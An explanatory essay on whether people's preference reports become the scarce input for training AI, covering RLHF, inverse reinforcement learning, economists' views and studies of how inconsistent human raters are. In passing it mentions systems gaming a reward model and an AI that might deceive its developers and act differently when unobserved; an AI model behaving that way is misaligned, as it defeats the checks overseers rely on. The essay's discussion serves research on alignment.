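# Human preference reports as a scarce input once AI outperforms people elsewhere

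## The idea that people's preferences become the last human input

Companies that build AI systems such as chatbots and coding agents train them in two broad stages. In the first, a model learns to predict text from an enormous collection of writing. This gives it broad knowledge but no settled way of behaving, so it might continue a question with an answer or with ten more questions. In the second, the developer trains the model towards an alignment target, which is whatever the training process treats as the standard for how an AI system should behave. The target can be a set of tests that a program has to pass, a written list of principles, or a large record of which answers people said they preferred. Developers usually combine several of these.

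People contribute to the target mainly through preference reports, which are statements of what they prefer. A person can give one by choosing between two answers, rating one, or explaining what they want. An experience report is a person's statement of how something feels or felt to them, for example that a conversation was comforting or that a synthetic voice was grating.

As AI passes people at one skill after another, people's reports of their own preferences may turn out to be the one input that developers still have to get from them. A machine can be better than a person at mathematics, but it is hard to see how it could be better at having that person's preferences. On this view, people are by definition the source of information on human values.

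### From a choice to a trained system

The best-known way of turning preference reports into behaviour is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Suppose a user asks how to tell a landlord that they are moving out early. The system writes two replies, and an annotator (a person who compares or rates AI outputs for training or testing) picks one. Many annotators do this many thousands of times, over all sorts of requests.

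The developer then trains a second model, the reward model, to score outputs as people would. The usual tool is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula that turns pairwise choices into scores. The larger the gap between two replies' scores, the more likely people are to choose the higher-scoring one. Two replies with equal scores should each be chosen half the time. With a gap of one point, the higher-scoring reply should be chosen about 73% of the time, and with a gap of three points, about 95%. Training adjusts the scores until they fit the annotators' choices.

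The last step involves no annotators. The AI system writes new replies, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring replies more probable. Developers usually add a penalty for drifting too far from the system's earlier behaviour, because otherwise the system tends to find strange outputs that score well but that nobody would like. The reward model thus extends the influence of a modest number of human choices to a vast number of replies that no person reads.

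### Skill and preference

An annotator's choice can reflect a judgement of skill or a preference. If someone comparing two short programs picks the first because the second crashes, that is a judgement of skill, based on a fact about the programs. If both programs run, and they pick the first because they will have to maintain it and like its plainer style, the choice is a preference and depends on facts about them. One way to tell the two apart is to ask whether anybody else could settle the matter without consulting the annotator. Someone else can judge a proof, and a better mathematician will judge it better, but a better letter-writer has no special authority on which of two letters a person would rather send to their sister.

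AI has overtaken experts at much of the work that depends on skill. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports that the model scored 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a collection of very difficult mathematics problems, and had already helped to solve long-standing problems that no expert had solved. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) cites formally verified progress on the Navier–Stokes problem and a formalization of the generalized Riemann hypothesis in Lean, a language in which a computer checks each step of a proof. When a computer has checked a proof this way, an annotator's opinion on whether it is correct adds very little.

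People still catch some of AI's errors of skill. Kelly and colleagues, who work at Google, tested 18 models on questions that most people find trivial, such as how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The five best models got 96% to 98% of the questions right in a single attempt, but averaged only 85.8% when scored on whether they consistently answered closely related versions of a question correctly. Most of the wrong answers came from misreading images. These are failures of perception and reliability, and better models could avoid them without anyone learning more about what people want.

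Some tests of AI have no answer key. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) ranks models on physics reasoning and factual knowledge, among other things, but the company relies on human graders for a benchmark on building interactive 3D experiences. These graders presumably mix two kinds of judgement, whether the scene works and whether it is any good to play with.

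Much work falls outside both of the easy cases. Choosing a promising research question is a skill, since some people are plainly better at it than others, but no program can check the choice. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) argues that there is a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks where success is easy to verify and its performance on open-ended ones. Part of the evidence comes from an experiment in which all three also took part, reported in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026). The researchers took the central questions of two unpublished papers and gave each to an AI agent, with six days, $3,000 of model usage and further credit for computing. The original authors then graded the agents' papers as if they were conference submissions. The agents did all of the engineering without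 help, but their papers scored 2 out of 6 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. The agents had tested their ideas on small or artificial datasets, left more than half of the usage budget unspent, and answered criticism by adding caveats when they should have started again.

Two papers are a small sample, the graders knew they were reading an AI's work, and developers have released stronger models since. But METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, has found something similar with different tasks. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), models scored philosophical arguments in one METR exercise and did worse than people. In another, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of them useful. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving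 rapidly* that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure.

The gap probably exists because reinforcement learning works best where a computer can check the answer and give unlimited exact feedback at almost no cost. Where success is vague or slow to appear, developers have to rely on human opinion. The gap therefore raises demand for human judgement today. But it only weakly supports the idea that preferences come last, because taste in research questions is a skill that AI could acquire. The case for preference reports would then have to rest on something else.

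### What economists expect to stay scarce

Economists have asked more broadly what will be scarce if machines can produce nearly anything cheaply. According to standard trade theory, even if machines are better at every task, it can still be efficient to leave people the tasks at which they are least far behind. This argument isn't specific to preferences, and it leaves open whether the remaining work would pay enough to live on.

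Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) argue in *Some Simple Economics of AGI* that the scarce input is checking AI's work. In their model, the cost of automating a task falls as computing power and recorded knowledge grow, while the cost of verifying the result falls far more slowly, if at all, because it depends on human time and experience. The gap between what AI agents can do and what people can afford to verify therefore widens. The danger lies in tasks that are cheap to automate but too expensive to check, where a firm can still profit by deploying the agent without verifying its work. The supply of checkers may also shrink, because automation removes the junior work through which people become experts, and the remaining experts turn their know-how into training data for their replacements. Catalini and colleagues also don't think AI can simply check AI, since models with the same blind spots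 will miss the same mistakes.

Mathematics doesn't fit this argument neatly. A computer can check a Lean proof that is far too long for anyone to read, so a person only has to confirm that the formal statement means what mathematicians intended. How hard it is to check work, at least in some fields, depends less on human biology than on whether someone has found a form that a machine can check. The remaining question of what was intended looks much more like a preference report than an audit. Catalini and colleagues' account allows for this, since they picture future firms as a sandwich, with human intent on top, machine execution in the middle and human verification underneath.

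The economist Alex Imas, of the University of Chicago and Google DeepMind, gives a different answer in MIT FutureTech's *What will be scarce?* (2026). He expects growth in what he calls the relational sector, the goods and services that buyers value more because a person had a part in them. The piece opens with Starbucks, which spent years automating its shops, decided this was a mistake, and is now hiring more baristas per store. In an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Imas described an experiment in which people bid real money for an art print. When they believed only one copy existed, they valued a print by a person much more than one by an AI. When they were told there were 500 copies, the price of the human print fell a lot, but the price of the AI print did not change. Imas thinks the buyers were paying for a connection with one artist and already saw AI art as a commodity.

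One art print is weak evidence for a forecast about a whole economy, and Imas complains that nobody has collected the demand data such a forecast would need. In the same conversation, Phil Trammell, head of economics at the research group Epoch, doubted that the relational sector would take a large share of spending. He suggested that an economist in medieval Mongolia might have reasoned that people would soon have all the yurts and yogurt they could use and would spend the rest of their money on singers. Instead, people invented new things to buy, and the share of spending that goes to singers stayed negligible.

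Imas's sector is an example of what some of the automation literature calls a "preference limit", in which people keep a task because customers prefer a person to do it, even though a machine does it better. Chess has flourished since computers became unbeatable, because spectators want to see people play. These limits can disappear, because tastes change. A "moral limit" covers tasks that people believe a person ought to do, such as sentencing a defendant. Some accounts include AI alignment among these tasks. A good enough machine will eventually weaken this belief if it rests even partly on results, but no improvement in the machine can weaken it if it concerns only who decides.

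These arguments are easy to confuse, partly because most of them use the word "preference". In a coffee shop where machines make the coffee, Catalini and colleagues would worry about a shortage of inspectors who can tell whether the machines are safe. Imas would be interested in the barista, whose presence customers will pay for. A third argument is about the customers themselves, who know whether they wanted a coffee and whether they enjoyed sitting there. Checking, human company and preference reports could each be scarce without the other two being scarce. The discussion from here on concerns the third claim, that developers will need people's reports of what they prefer and how things feel, and will find good ones hard to get.

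The moral limit only partly supports that claim. If a machine could predict every answer people would give, someone who wanted their reports only for information would have no reason to keep asking, but someone who thinks people ought to set the alignment target would still think so.

### Too few reports, or too few good ones

Preference reports are plentiful in number, so it may seem odd to call them scarce. More than a billion people use AI, and many of them can rate an answer with one click. Developers who need more reports can buy them on the market for human data.

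A preference report is most useful for training when the person has thought about it, when neither the system being judged nor other people's ratings have influenced it, and when the developer can be confident that it came from a person. A click on a thumbs-up symbol may meet none of these conditions. The user may have skimmed the answer or liked it because it flattered them, or the click may have come from software.

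The first of these conditions gets harder to meet as AI improves, because there is more to read. Comparing two replies to a landlord question takes a minute. The experts who graded the agents' research for Kirgis and colleagues needed days for each review, which is why the experiment covered only two papers. Academic peer review already has a similar problem. Kirgis and colleagues report that submissions to AI conferences have grown so fast that many papers go to reviewers without the right expertise. When the NeurIPS conference sent the same papers to two separate committees, in 2014 and again in 2021, the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected if reviewed again. Peer review depends mostly on skill, but a preference report on a long piece of work takes as much time and attention.

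Collecting more reports makes up for some of these defects but not others. Suppose that each rating differs from the person's considered view by a random amount, typically one point on a ten-point scale. Averaging ten thousand ratings reduces the random error to about a hundredth of a point. But if the raters also overrate long answers by half a point, the average for those answers will still be half a point too high, however many ratings are added.

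## Whether anything else could tell AI what people want

Written out in steps, the argument that developers will always need people's preference reports goes like this:

1. To make an AI system act as people want, developers need to know what people want.
2. What someone wants is a fact about that person, so an AI system can't work it out just by getting better at mathematics, programming or any other skill.
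3. Only the person's own report can reveal that fact.
4. An AI system can't supply the report in the person's place.

Therefore, however capable AI becomes, developers will still need reports from people.

Premise 3 is too strong as stated. Parents work out what a baby wants long before it can talk, and a shopkeeper can learn what regular customers like without asking them. Developers have at least four other sources of information: what people do, what they have already written, what happens in their brains and bodies, and principles set down in advance.

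### Learning from what people do

Economists have inferred preferences from choices for decades, and machine-learning researchers have a similar method called inverse reinforcement learning. It starts with behaviour and looks for a reward function that would explain it. A reward function scores each action in each situation, and ordinary reinforcement learning starts with one. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe what they believe is the inverse method's largest published real-world use. Researchers fitted a model to 110 million Google Maps trips to learn how travellers weigh traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery. The resulting recommendations improved route quality by 16% to 24%.

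The method suits route planning because most people take fairly sensible routes to places they want to reach. As Rawat and Rust explain, economists and machine-learning researchers both assume that people choose rationally, apart from random variation. But people also make systematic mistakes, and the method can't distinguish a mistake that someone repeats every day from a preference.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, asked what an observer could learn about a person's preferences without assuming the person is rational. They describe a person as a reward function, which represents what the person wants, and a planner, which turns those wants into behaviour and contains all of the person's good sense, habits and biases. The observer has to work out both from behaviour alone. To make this as easy as possible,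 Armstrong and Mindermann let the observer know in advance what the person would do in every situation.

Suppose that Tom has a cake in the fridge. Every morning he leaves it alone, and every night he eats a slice. Here are four explanations, with the points that Tom's reward function would give to each action:

| Explanation | Morning | Night | How Tom chooses | What an AI would do for him |
|---|---|---|---|---|
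| Rational, with reward R | leave 1, eat 0 | leave 0, eat 1 | Takes the higher score | Serve cake at night |
| Anti-rational, with reward minus R | leave −1, eat 0 | leave 0, eat −1 | Takes the lower score | Serve cake at breakfast and hide it at night |
| No reward at all | leave 0, eat 0 | leave 0, eat 0 | Follows a fixed rule: leave it in the morning, eat it at night | Nothing, since no outcome is better for him |
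| Weak-willed | leave 1, eat 0 | leave 1, eat 0 | Takes the higher score in the morning, but gives in to a craving at night | Get rid of the cake |

All four predict exactly the same behaviour, so watching Tom for another year wouldn't distinguish them, but an AI system trying to help him would act differently under each. The problem is general, since Armstrong and Mindermann prove that for any behaviour and any reward function, some planner connects the two. The system can't avoid the problem by being cautious either, because whatever it does, its choice is at least half as bad under some reward function as the worst mistake it could have made.

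Occam's razor is the usual rule for choosing between explanations that fit equally well: take the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Any explanation of Tom has to reproduce his behaviour, so it can't be much shorter than the shortest program for the behaviour alone. The no-reward explanation is that program with a line added to set the reward to zero. The rational explanation adds a point for whatever action the program produces and an instruction to take the highest score. Both are therefore almost as short as an explanation can be. Turning any explanation into its opposite takes only two minus signs, one on the reward and one on the planner, so simplicity can't distinguish what someone wants from the reverse.

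Most people would believe an explanation in which Tom has ordinary wants and weaknesses, but that explanation is probably longer. For a real person, it would have to explain, for instance, why hearing an irrelevant number seems to affect what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine, and by how much. Armstrong and Mindermann offer this part as a conjecture. The shortest program for a human being may contain goals and biases as separate parts, but even then the problem with the minus signs would remain.

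Physics has the same problem, but it doesn't matter to a physicist who only wants predictions. Physicists explain the world by laws and starting conditions, and silly explanations are possible there too, such as a single "law" that lists everything that ever happens. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* contrasts physics with preferences, pointing out that a physicist who only wants predictions can use either of two theories that always predict the same thing. An AI system in Tom's kitchen has to act on the explanation itself, and its choice between R and minus R determines when he gets cake.

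People do manage to understand each other. Armstrong and Mindermann think this is because people share normative assumptions, which are beliefs about what people are likely to want and what counts as a mistake. *Normative assumptions*, a post that builds on their result, gives an example. People offer more for a product after hearing an unrelated high number. They would probably also offer more to a seller who compliments them than to one who insults them, and might offer more if the exchange were going to be broadcast. The post counts the effect of the number as a bias, the effect of the broadcast as perfectly rational, and the effect of the seller's manner as something in between. The offers could be identical in all three cases, so the distinction has to come from a view about what ought to matter to a buyer.

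*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) suggests a more general assumption, that people make sensible use of limited time and mental effort. On this view, Tom may fall back on habit at night because he is too tired to plan. The assumption makes an anti-rational Tom very unlikely and gives more weight to choices he thought about for longer. It may well be the best available way around the result, but it is still an assumption that the observer brings to the data.

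Even a reasonable planner's choices can leave some of their preferences unknown. Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, studied what an observer can infer from someone who is still finding out what they like, such as a film viewer who tries several genres before settling on thrillers. If the observer can assume only that the viewer's average loss from bad choices shrinks towards zero, the observer can at most be sure of learning which option is best. Once the viewer watches only thrillers, their choices don't reveal whether they would mildly dislike a comedy or hate it. To learn how highly the viewer scores each option, the observer needs to know how an option's score affects the chance of picking it. The Bradley-Terry model assumes this kind of link for pairs of options.

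*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) also notes that people don't always behave as they would want a machine to behave. Someone who drives too close to the car in front may want a self-driving taxi to keep its distance. A developer will learn more about that preference by asking the driver than by watching them drive.

### Why asking doesn't avoid the problem

If Tom later says he wishes he hadn't eaten the cake, he may be weak-willed, but his statement can't establish this by itself, because speech is also behaviour and Armstrong and Mindermann's result applies to it too. An anti-rational Tom might say the opposite of what he wants, and a Tom with no wants might say it out of habit. More realistically, he may have enjoyed the cake and feel that he ought to sound sorry. Developers can't solve this by training a lie detector on labelled examples because, as *Normative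 assumptions* points out, the labels are also human answers.

People's reports are usable only if we assume that their answers, despite errors, tend to point towards what they want. The Bradley-Terry model in RLHF includes this assumption. If the sign of its scores were reversed, the same choices would train a system to write replies that people dislike. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2026), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, make the general point that RLHF must assume some model of how people's hidden reward functions produce their stated preferences. If the model is poor, the system may learn the wrong reward.

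Reports still have an advantage over other behaviour. Tom might eat cake because he is hungry, because he always does, or because there is nothing else in the fridge. If his sister asks whether she should stop buying it, their shared language largely fixes what "yes" means. He can also tell her which of his actions he regards as mistakes, which she couldn't learn just from seeing him eat cake.

The two sources may work better together. Commenting on Armstrong's *Learning human preferences* (2020), Sammy Martin proposes comparing what people do with what they approve of. If both reflect the same underlying wants, any difference between them is a clue to bias. For example, people tend to act less patiently than their stated preferences suggest. A developer would still have to decide which source to believe, but would probably need fewer assumptions than with either source alone.

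### What people have already written

People have described what they want for thousands of years, in letters, novels, reviews and court records, and language models train on a great deal of it. In principle, the result applies to this material too. An algorithm could treat every text only as something a person did, without learning anything from its literal meaning, much as a listener might treat a dishonest politician's speech.

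Armstrong sees two possibilities. In the optimistic case, developers label a few examples of preferences and biases, the algorithm learns to tell them apart, and it can then use everything else people have written on the subject. In the pessimistic case, preferences and biases are so entangled that the algorithm makes mistakes on cases the labels don't cover. Greater intelligence wouldn't help in that case, because the categories aren't well defined.

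Language models have made the optimistic case look more likely. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite evidence that models learn roughly what people mean by words that carry a judgement, such as "helpful", by imitating human text. A chatbot told about Tom will probably guess that he is trying to cut down, because so many people have written about eating cake and regretting it.

But in that case the model is relying on reports that people gave earlier for other purposes. *Normative assumptions* calls everything that people train an AI on "essentially human answers of some sort". Writing therefore reduces the need for new reports but isn't an independent source. It also has gaps. Nobody has yet described using a product that comes out next year, and Tom may be one of the people who eat cake every night and don't regret it.

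### Looking inside the head

Brain measurements might show what a person wants when their behaviour fits more than one answer. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. Only one unlikely pair of cards could beat her hand, but Bob has been playing with great confidence. She calls, so they show their cards and the better hand wins. She may want the money and have judged from the cards that she will probably win, or she may want Bob, hope to flatter him by letting him win, and have judged from his confidence that he will. Both motives explain the call, although their reward functions are exact opposites in this hand. If an observer could read the procedure in Alice's head, a step that worked out the odds from the cards would suggest that she wants the money, and a step that assessed Bob's manner would suggest that she wants him.

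The observer would first need to know which brain activity corresponded to beliefs and which to preferences. A sequel to Armstrong's post, also called *Learning human preferences*, distinguishes between seeing how a system works inside and knowing what its parts mean. A complete wiring diagram doesn't come with labels such as "beliefs" and "preferences", and the simplest labelling is likely to be a bad one that puts nearly the whole system under a single label. Further assumptions help, such as that preferences change more slowly than beliefs.

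Researchers would probably get many of the labels by asking people. A racing heart can go with fear or delight, so researchers have to measure it and also ask the person how they feel. Once enough people have answered, the measurement could replace the question, and might work better for people who are embarrassed or can't speak. But it would still have been calibrated on people's reports of their experiences, and might need recalibrating for a kind of experience that nobody had reported before.

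### Written principles and predicted committees

Developers can train a system on written principles, but somebody has to choose them, and a principle like "be honest but kind" doesn't settle what to say about a friend's bad novel. A list of principles is in effect a very general preference report from the people who wrote it, and other people may want something else.

In a post about combining human and AI judgement to supervise AI systems, Bridgers, Jain and colleagues at Google DeepMind held that people are "definitionally" more accurate than AI about human values. Charlie Steiner objected in the comments that people's answers don't give direct access to an underlying truth. People answer differently in different contexts, and may disagree with their own answer when asked about it. He added that AI will eventually be able to predict how people behave in new situations.

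Bridgers, replying for the group, said they had meant that something is a human value only if people actually hold it. If nobody would endorse an AI's action, even under the best conditions, it isn't in line with human values. They hadn't meant that people are good at stating their values, since time pressure or poor incentives can lead them to misstate those values. She suggested a better wording, that people are by definition the source of information about human values, even if that information is hard to get out of them. Steiner accepted this.

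Under this definition, people's values can make an answer right even if the answer comes from somewhere else. The winner of an election is by definition the candidate with the most votes, but a good enough pollster could know the result before anyone has voted. The definition also requires someone to decide what the best conditions are, which is another normative assumption.

Bridgers then described how people might write a constitution for an AI system. Carefully chosen participants would discuss a series of questions, and the AI would turn their answers into a draft and show what the draft would mean in particular cases. The participants would then criticise the draft, and the AI could push back where the criticism contradicted what they had said earlier. Steiner took this to be a plan for making people more accurate, and thought it would fail. He argued that people aren't very consistent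 even in neutral settings, that their conclusions depend on things like what they happen to have read, and that some may regard their snap judgements as an important part of being human. He would rather have AI learn an idea of human values that is robust to inconsistency and disagreement. His objection is a good reason not to treat any single answer as final. But he doesn't identify a source other than people, because the AI would still have to learn this more robust idea from their inconsistent answers or other behaviour.

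Steiner's strongest argument is that a committee reviewing an AI's proposals is a physical system, and a good enough AI can predict physical systems. Before an important decision, the AI could predict what the committee would say and treat that as feedback, so the committee wouldn't need to meet if the prediction was accurate.

This is right as a claim about information, and it defeats premise 4. It also avoids much of the difficulty Armstrong and Mindermann raised. Armstrong (2019) writes in *Preferences as an (instinctive) stance* that a superintelligent AI could predict human behaviour perfectly and still conclude that people are fully rational. Steiner's AI only predicts the committee members' verdict, so it doesn't have to decide what they really want. But this works only if the verdict should count, so the standard is still what people would say if asked.

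Steiner also thought a real committee would be easier to manipulate than a predicted one. That is true of flattery or pressure outside the meeting. But if the proposal itself is misleading, an accurate prediction will show the committee being misled.

Bridgers replied by asking how anyone would know the predictions were accurate. Checking them would require some human input. The group agreed that if the predictions passed, people could then be less involved but would still be needed, because values change and systems drift. An AI might also learn to deceive its developers and behave differently once it was in use.

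This reply shows that developers need some reports, but perhaps not very many. If a predictor is right about 95% of the time, a random sample of roughly 460 questions is enough to measure its accuracy to within two percentage points, however many predictions it goes on to make. The measurement holds only for questions like those in the sample, and only if the system behaves the same whether or not someone is checking. Steiner was also talking about a future AI, and today's models still make many mistakes about individuals.

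### Whether preferences are the right target

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues object instead to premise 1, because they don't think AI should aim to satisfy people's preferences. A preference ranks one option above another without giving the reasons. People construct their preferences from their values, and sometimes those values don't yield a ranking. Someone choosing between a democratic country where they risk poverty and a secure one without political freedom may be unable to say that either is better. A reward model will give both options a score anyway. Preferences also change as people learn and reflect, and people can adapt to bad conditions until they no longer want anything better.

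Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would have AI systems follow standards that suit their role, as a self-driving car should follow the rules of the road. A good assistant would admit when it is unsure what its user wants, leave hard choices to the user, and refuse to harm other people. Everyone with a stake in the system would negotiate the standards. In one imagined case, most users say they would enjoy a model that can generate copyrighted stories, so adding up their preferences would favor allowing it. A negotiated standard might instead give copyright holders a veto.

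They also argue that much of RLHF already works this way. When annotators judge which reply is more helpful or less harmful, they are applying a standard, not reporting which reply they personally like. This is probably the strongest point they make against the idea that preference reports will be scarce, because applying a shared standard is largely a skill, and AI could learn to do it better than annotators. Much of what developers now collect as preferences may therefore be replaceable.

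The proposal by Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would still require people to say which standards they can accept. To reduce negotiation, it would sometimes use the standards people would hypothetically agree to, but developers would have to check that prediction like any other. An assistant would also have to learn each user's preferences to help them. Preferences would be evidence of what people value, but the AI would be aligned with the standards.

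### The strongest version of the argument

The argument still holds if premise 3 is about checking. Developers can learn what people want from many sources, but they can't tell whether a source is accurate without comparing it, at some point, with what people say when asked. Premise 4 then has to change too, because an AI system can predict people's reports but can't use those predictions to check themselves. Premise 1 should also allow for standards that people accept, as well as what they want.

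Babies and dogs are exceptions because they can't report what they want. People have to infer it, and can check their inferences only indirectly, for instance by seeing whether the crying stops. Everyone else has to give new reports whenever their values change, something appears that nobody has yet had a chance to like or dislike, or developers replace the AI system.

Each report matters more in this version, though it doesn't imply that developers will need many of them. If a few hundred answers are used to check everything else, there may be nothing left to correct those answers with.

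## How consistent people's stated preferences are

A developer who relies on people's answers to check everything else needs to know how consistent those answers are. The simplest way to find out is to ask a person the same question again. How often they give the same answer is called test-retest consistency.

Someone who chooses between two replies by tossing a coin will match their earlier answer half the time, so a test-retest consistency of 50% is no better than chance. Someone with a real preference can still score well below 100%. If an annotator picks reply A 80% of the time, they will pick A on both of two occasions 64% of the time and B on both occasions 4% of the time, which gives a consistency of 68%.

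### Answers without an opinion behind them

In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse reported on a survey that asked the same Americans the same policy questions three times over four years. On a typical question, only about 13 in 20 people took the same side in two consecutive interviews, compared with the 10 in 20 expected by chance. Answers were least stable on whether government or private business should handle areas such as housing and utilities.

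Answers from the first round predicted those from the third as well as answers from the second round did. If people had been gradually changing their minds, the more recent answers should have predicted better. Converse concluded that some people had firm opinions and the rest were answering more or less at random. If 30% have firm opinions and the other 70% guess, half of the guessers will match their earlier answer by luck, so 65% of all respondents, or 13 in 20, will give the same answer twice.

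A non-attitude is an answer from someone who has no opinion on the question. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, apply the idea to AI training. They explain that people give such answers to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant, and that survey results can shift dramatically when "I don't know" is an option.

Converse's figures don't prove that so many people were guessing, because steady but weak opinions and a vague question could produce much the same pattern. The same people were far more consistent about which party they supported than about any policy, so having no opinion on one question is a poor reason to discount someone's answers to another.

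### Opinions that depend on the question

People can also give contradictory answers when they have plenty of information. In *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971) showed 173 students pairs of imaginary bets. In one pair, the safe bet offered a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1. The long shot offered a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2. Each bet is worth about $3.95 on average.

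The students chose which bet they would rather play from each pair, which had a safe bet and a long shot. After about an hour of other work, they named the lowest price at which they would sell each bet. Someone who prefers the safe bet should ask more for it, but 127 of the students (73%) asked more for the long shot every time they had chosen the safe bet.

Lichtenstein and Slovic think people set a price by starting from the amount they could win and adjusting it downwards. They think the odds matter more in a choice between two bets because it has no such starting point. Carelessness would have produced contradictions in both directions, but 83% of the students never chose the long shot and then priced the safe bet higher. The students also felt as strongly about the choices they later contradicted as about the others. In another experiment, 14 students played for real money and heard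 their own earlier answers before making a final decision. They still asked more for the long shot in over half of the cases where they had chosen the safe bet.

A constructed preference is one that a person forms while answering, so it depends on how the question is asked. The psychologist Paul Slovic made the general case that preferences are constructed in a 1995 article. As Ghafouri and colleagues summarise it, people don't have a complete ranking of everything they might be offered, and instead build a preference on the spot from whatever considerations seem relevant.

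Test-retest checks can miss preferences that change with how the question is asked. A student might choose the safe bet over the long shot every time, yet put a higher price on the long shot every time, and so look perfectly consistent on each task. Similarly, developers could get different rankings from the same annotators depending on whether they collect choices between two replies or ratings out of 100.

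### Choosing between kidney patients

In the largest of the recent retests, *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) asked people which of two imaginary patients should get the only available kidney. Each session had 60 comparisons, and participants could do up to five sessions, typically about two days apart. Six of the comparisons came up twice in every session. The researchers shuffled the order of the facts and swapped the patients' positions to make the repeats harder to recognise.

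Eight facts described each patient. In one easy case, the first patient stood to gain five more years of life than the second, but the other seven facts all favoured the second. In one harder case, the first patient was obese, had no children, didn't drink and had no criminal record. The second was of normal weight, had three children, had one drink a day and had two convictions for serious crimes.

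The results cover the 404 people who gave valid answers in at least three sessions. On average, they departed from their own usual answer 6% to 20% of the time, depending on the case, and more often in cases with more trade-offs. Someone who answered by tossing a coin six to ten times would depart from their more frequent answer about 34% to 38% of the time, so the 20% rate is about half of what random answers would produce.

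People changed their answers most on cases where their other answers suggested they had almost no preference between the options. People who weighed more of the facts were also less consistent. Slower answers tended to be less consistent too, but this tendency was weaker.

Keswani and colleagues then trained models to predict each person's choices. They grouped participants by how often their answers changed and by how much a model of their decisions changed between sessions. One kind of model had an error rate 16 percentage points higher for people who were unstable on both measures than for people who were stable on both. The gap was 5 points for a language model trained on everyone's answers together.

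Part of that gap comes from how the researchers measured it. If a model has learned someone's usual answer and that person gives an unusual one, the model's prediction counts as an error. But in three of the four tests, prediction errors for the unstable group also grew with the number of questions since training. Random slips would cause as many errors on the first day as on the last, so some people were probably changing how they decided.

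The more consistent participants changed too, relying more heavily over time on whichever fact mattered most to them. They may have been tired and taking a shortcut, or they may have worked out what they cared about. A developer would want to ignore the change if it came from fatigue and follow it if it came from reflection. Keswani and colleagues point out that a record of choices isn't enough to decide between these explanations.

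Participants were members of the public making hypothetical decisions over a matter of days. Transplant doctors might behave differently, and opinions might shift further over months. The 404 people who kept coming back were fewer than a third of the 1,410 who took part. If they were more conscientious than those who dropped out, the figures understate how often people change their answers.

### Ratings of chatbots

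Most datasets used in RLHF can't be used to test whether annotators are consistent, because the same person rarely rates the same thing twice. Ghafouri and colleagues found two that allow a partial check. In PRISM, people rated chatbots' replies on a 100-point scale. In *PluriHarms* (2026), American annotators rated how harmful English-language requests to an AI system were, also out of 100.

Ghafouri and colleagues looked for pairs of very similar items rated by the same person, and counted a pair as inconsistent if the ratings differed by at least 15 points. In PRISM, they report 136 inconsistent pairs out of 683 (19.9%). But an appendix to the paper gives a rate of 55% for about 44,000 pairs with the same cut-offs, so the true rate is unclear. Both figures also include pairs where the prompts matched but the replies may not have. Only 65 of the 136 inconsistent pairs had the same prompt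 and the same reply. In the rest, the annotator may have given different scores because one reply was better.

In PluriHarms, 240 of 673 pairs of ratings (35.7%) were inconsistent. These ratings cover only seven pairs of requests, and in four of those, Ghafouri and colleagues thought one request was more harmful than the other. The three pairs they judged equivalent are a better test of consistency. For these, an annotator's two ratings were within 15 points of each other 71% of the time, but more than 30 points apart 17% of the time. One annotator gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to a reworded version.

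In PRISM, a user typed "Hello", and the chatbot replied "Hi there! How can I help you today?" The same person rated this reply 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. It is hard to think of a preference that would explain all three scores, though the person may have been comparing the greeting with whatever they had just seen.

The greeting is one of 44 cases in which a person gave identical replies from the same model scores that differed by at least 15 points. Ghafouri and colleagues classed 57% of these cases as non-attitudes and 32% as constructed preferences. These percentages apply only to the 44 cases, which the researchers had selected for inconsistency, and not to PRISM ratings as a whole. The researchers also classed a case as a non-attitude largely because they couldn't think of a plausible preference behind it. They put all 18 cases involving greetings, thanks and similar small talk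 in that category.

When they removed the most inconsistent annotators from PluriHarms, the majority verdict on whether a request was harmful reversed for 18.6% of requests. They measured inconsistency by comparing how widely each annotator's ratings varied among requests on one theme, such as self-harm, with how widely they varied among requests drawn at random from everything that person had rated. Nobody rated the same request twice, so the measure doesn't show whether people would repeat their own ratings.

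This measure could penalise good judgement. Requests about self-harm range from a worried parent's question to a demand for instructions, and an annotator who gives these very different scores may be paying attention. The half of annotators with more varied ratings also rated requests as less harmful, by 13 points on average, so removing such annotators makes the panel stricter. The 18.6% figure is good evidence that verdicts depend on who is on the panel, but it does little to show that the people removed had no real views.

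### When someone switches the answer

Annotators may not remember their choices well enough to notice if somebody changes them. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) asked 50 people on a paid research website to compare 20 pairs of AI replies each. After some of the comparisons, a new page showed participants the reply they had chosen and asked why it was better. Four times per person, the page instead showed the rejected reply, under a heading that identified it as their choice.

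Participants pointed out only 18 of the 200 switches, so 91% went undetected. One person had chosen a reply explaining that Lucifer's link with the morning star came from the planet Venus. The page then swapped in a reply that confused Lucifer with a planet, and the person praised its information as specific and accurate.

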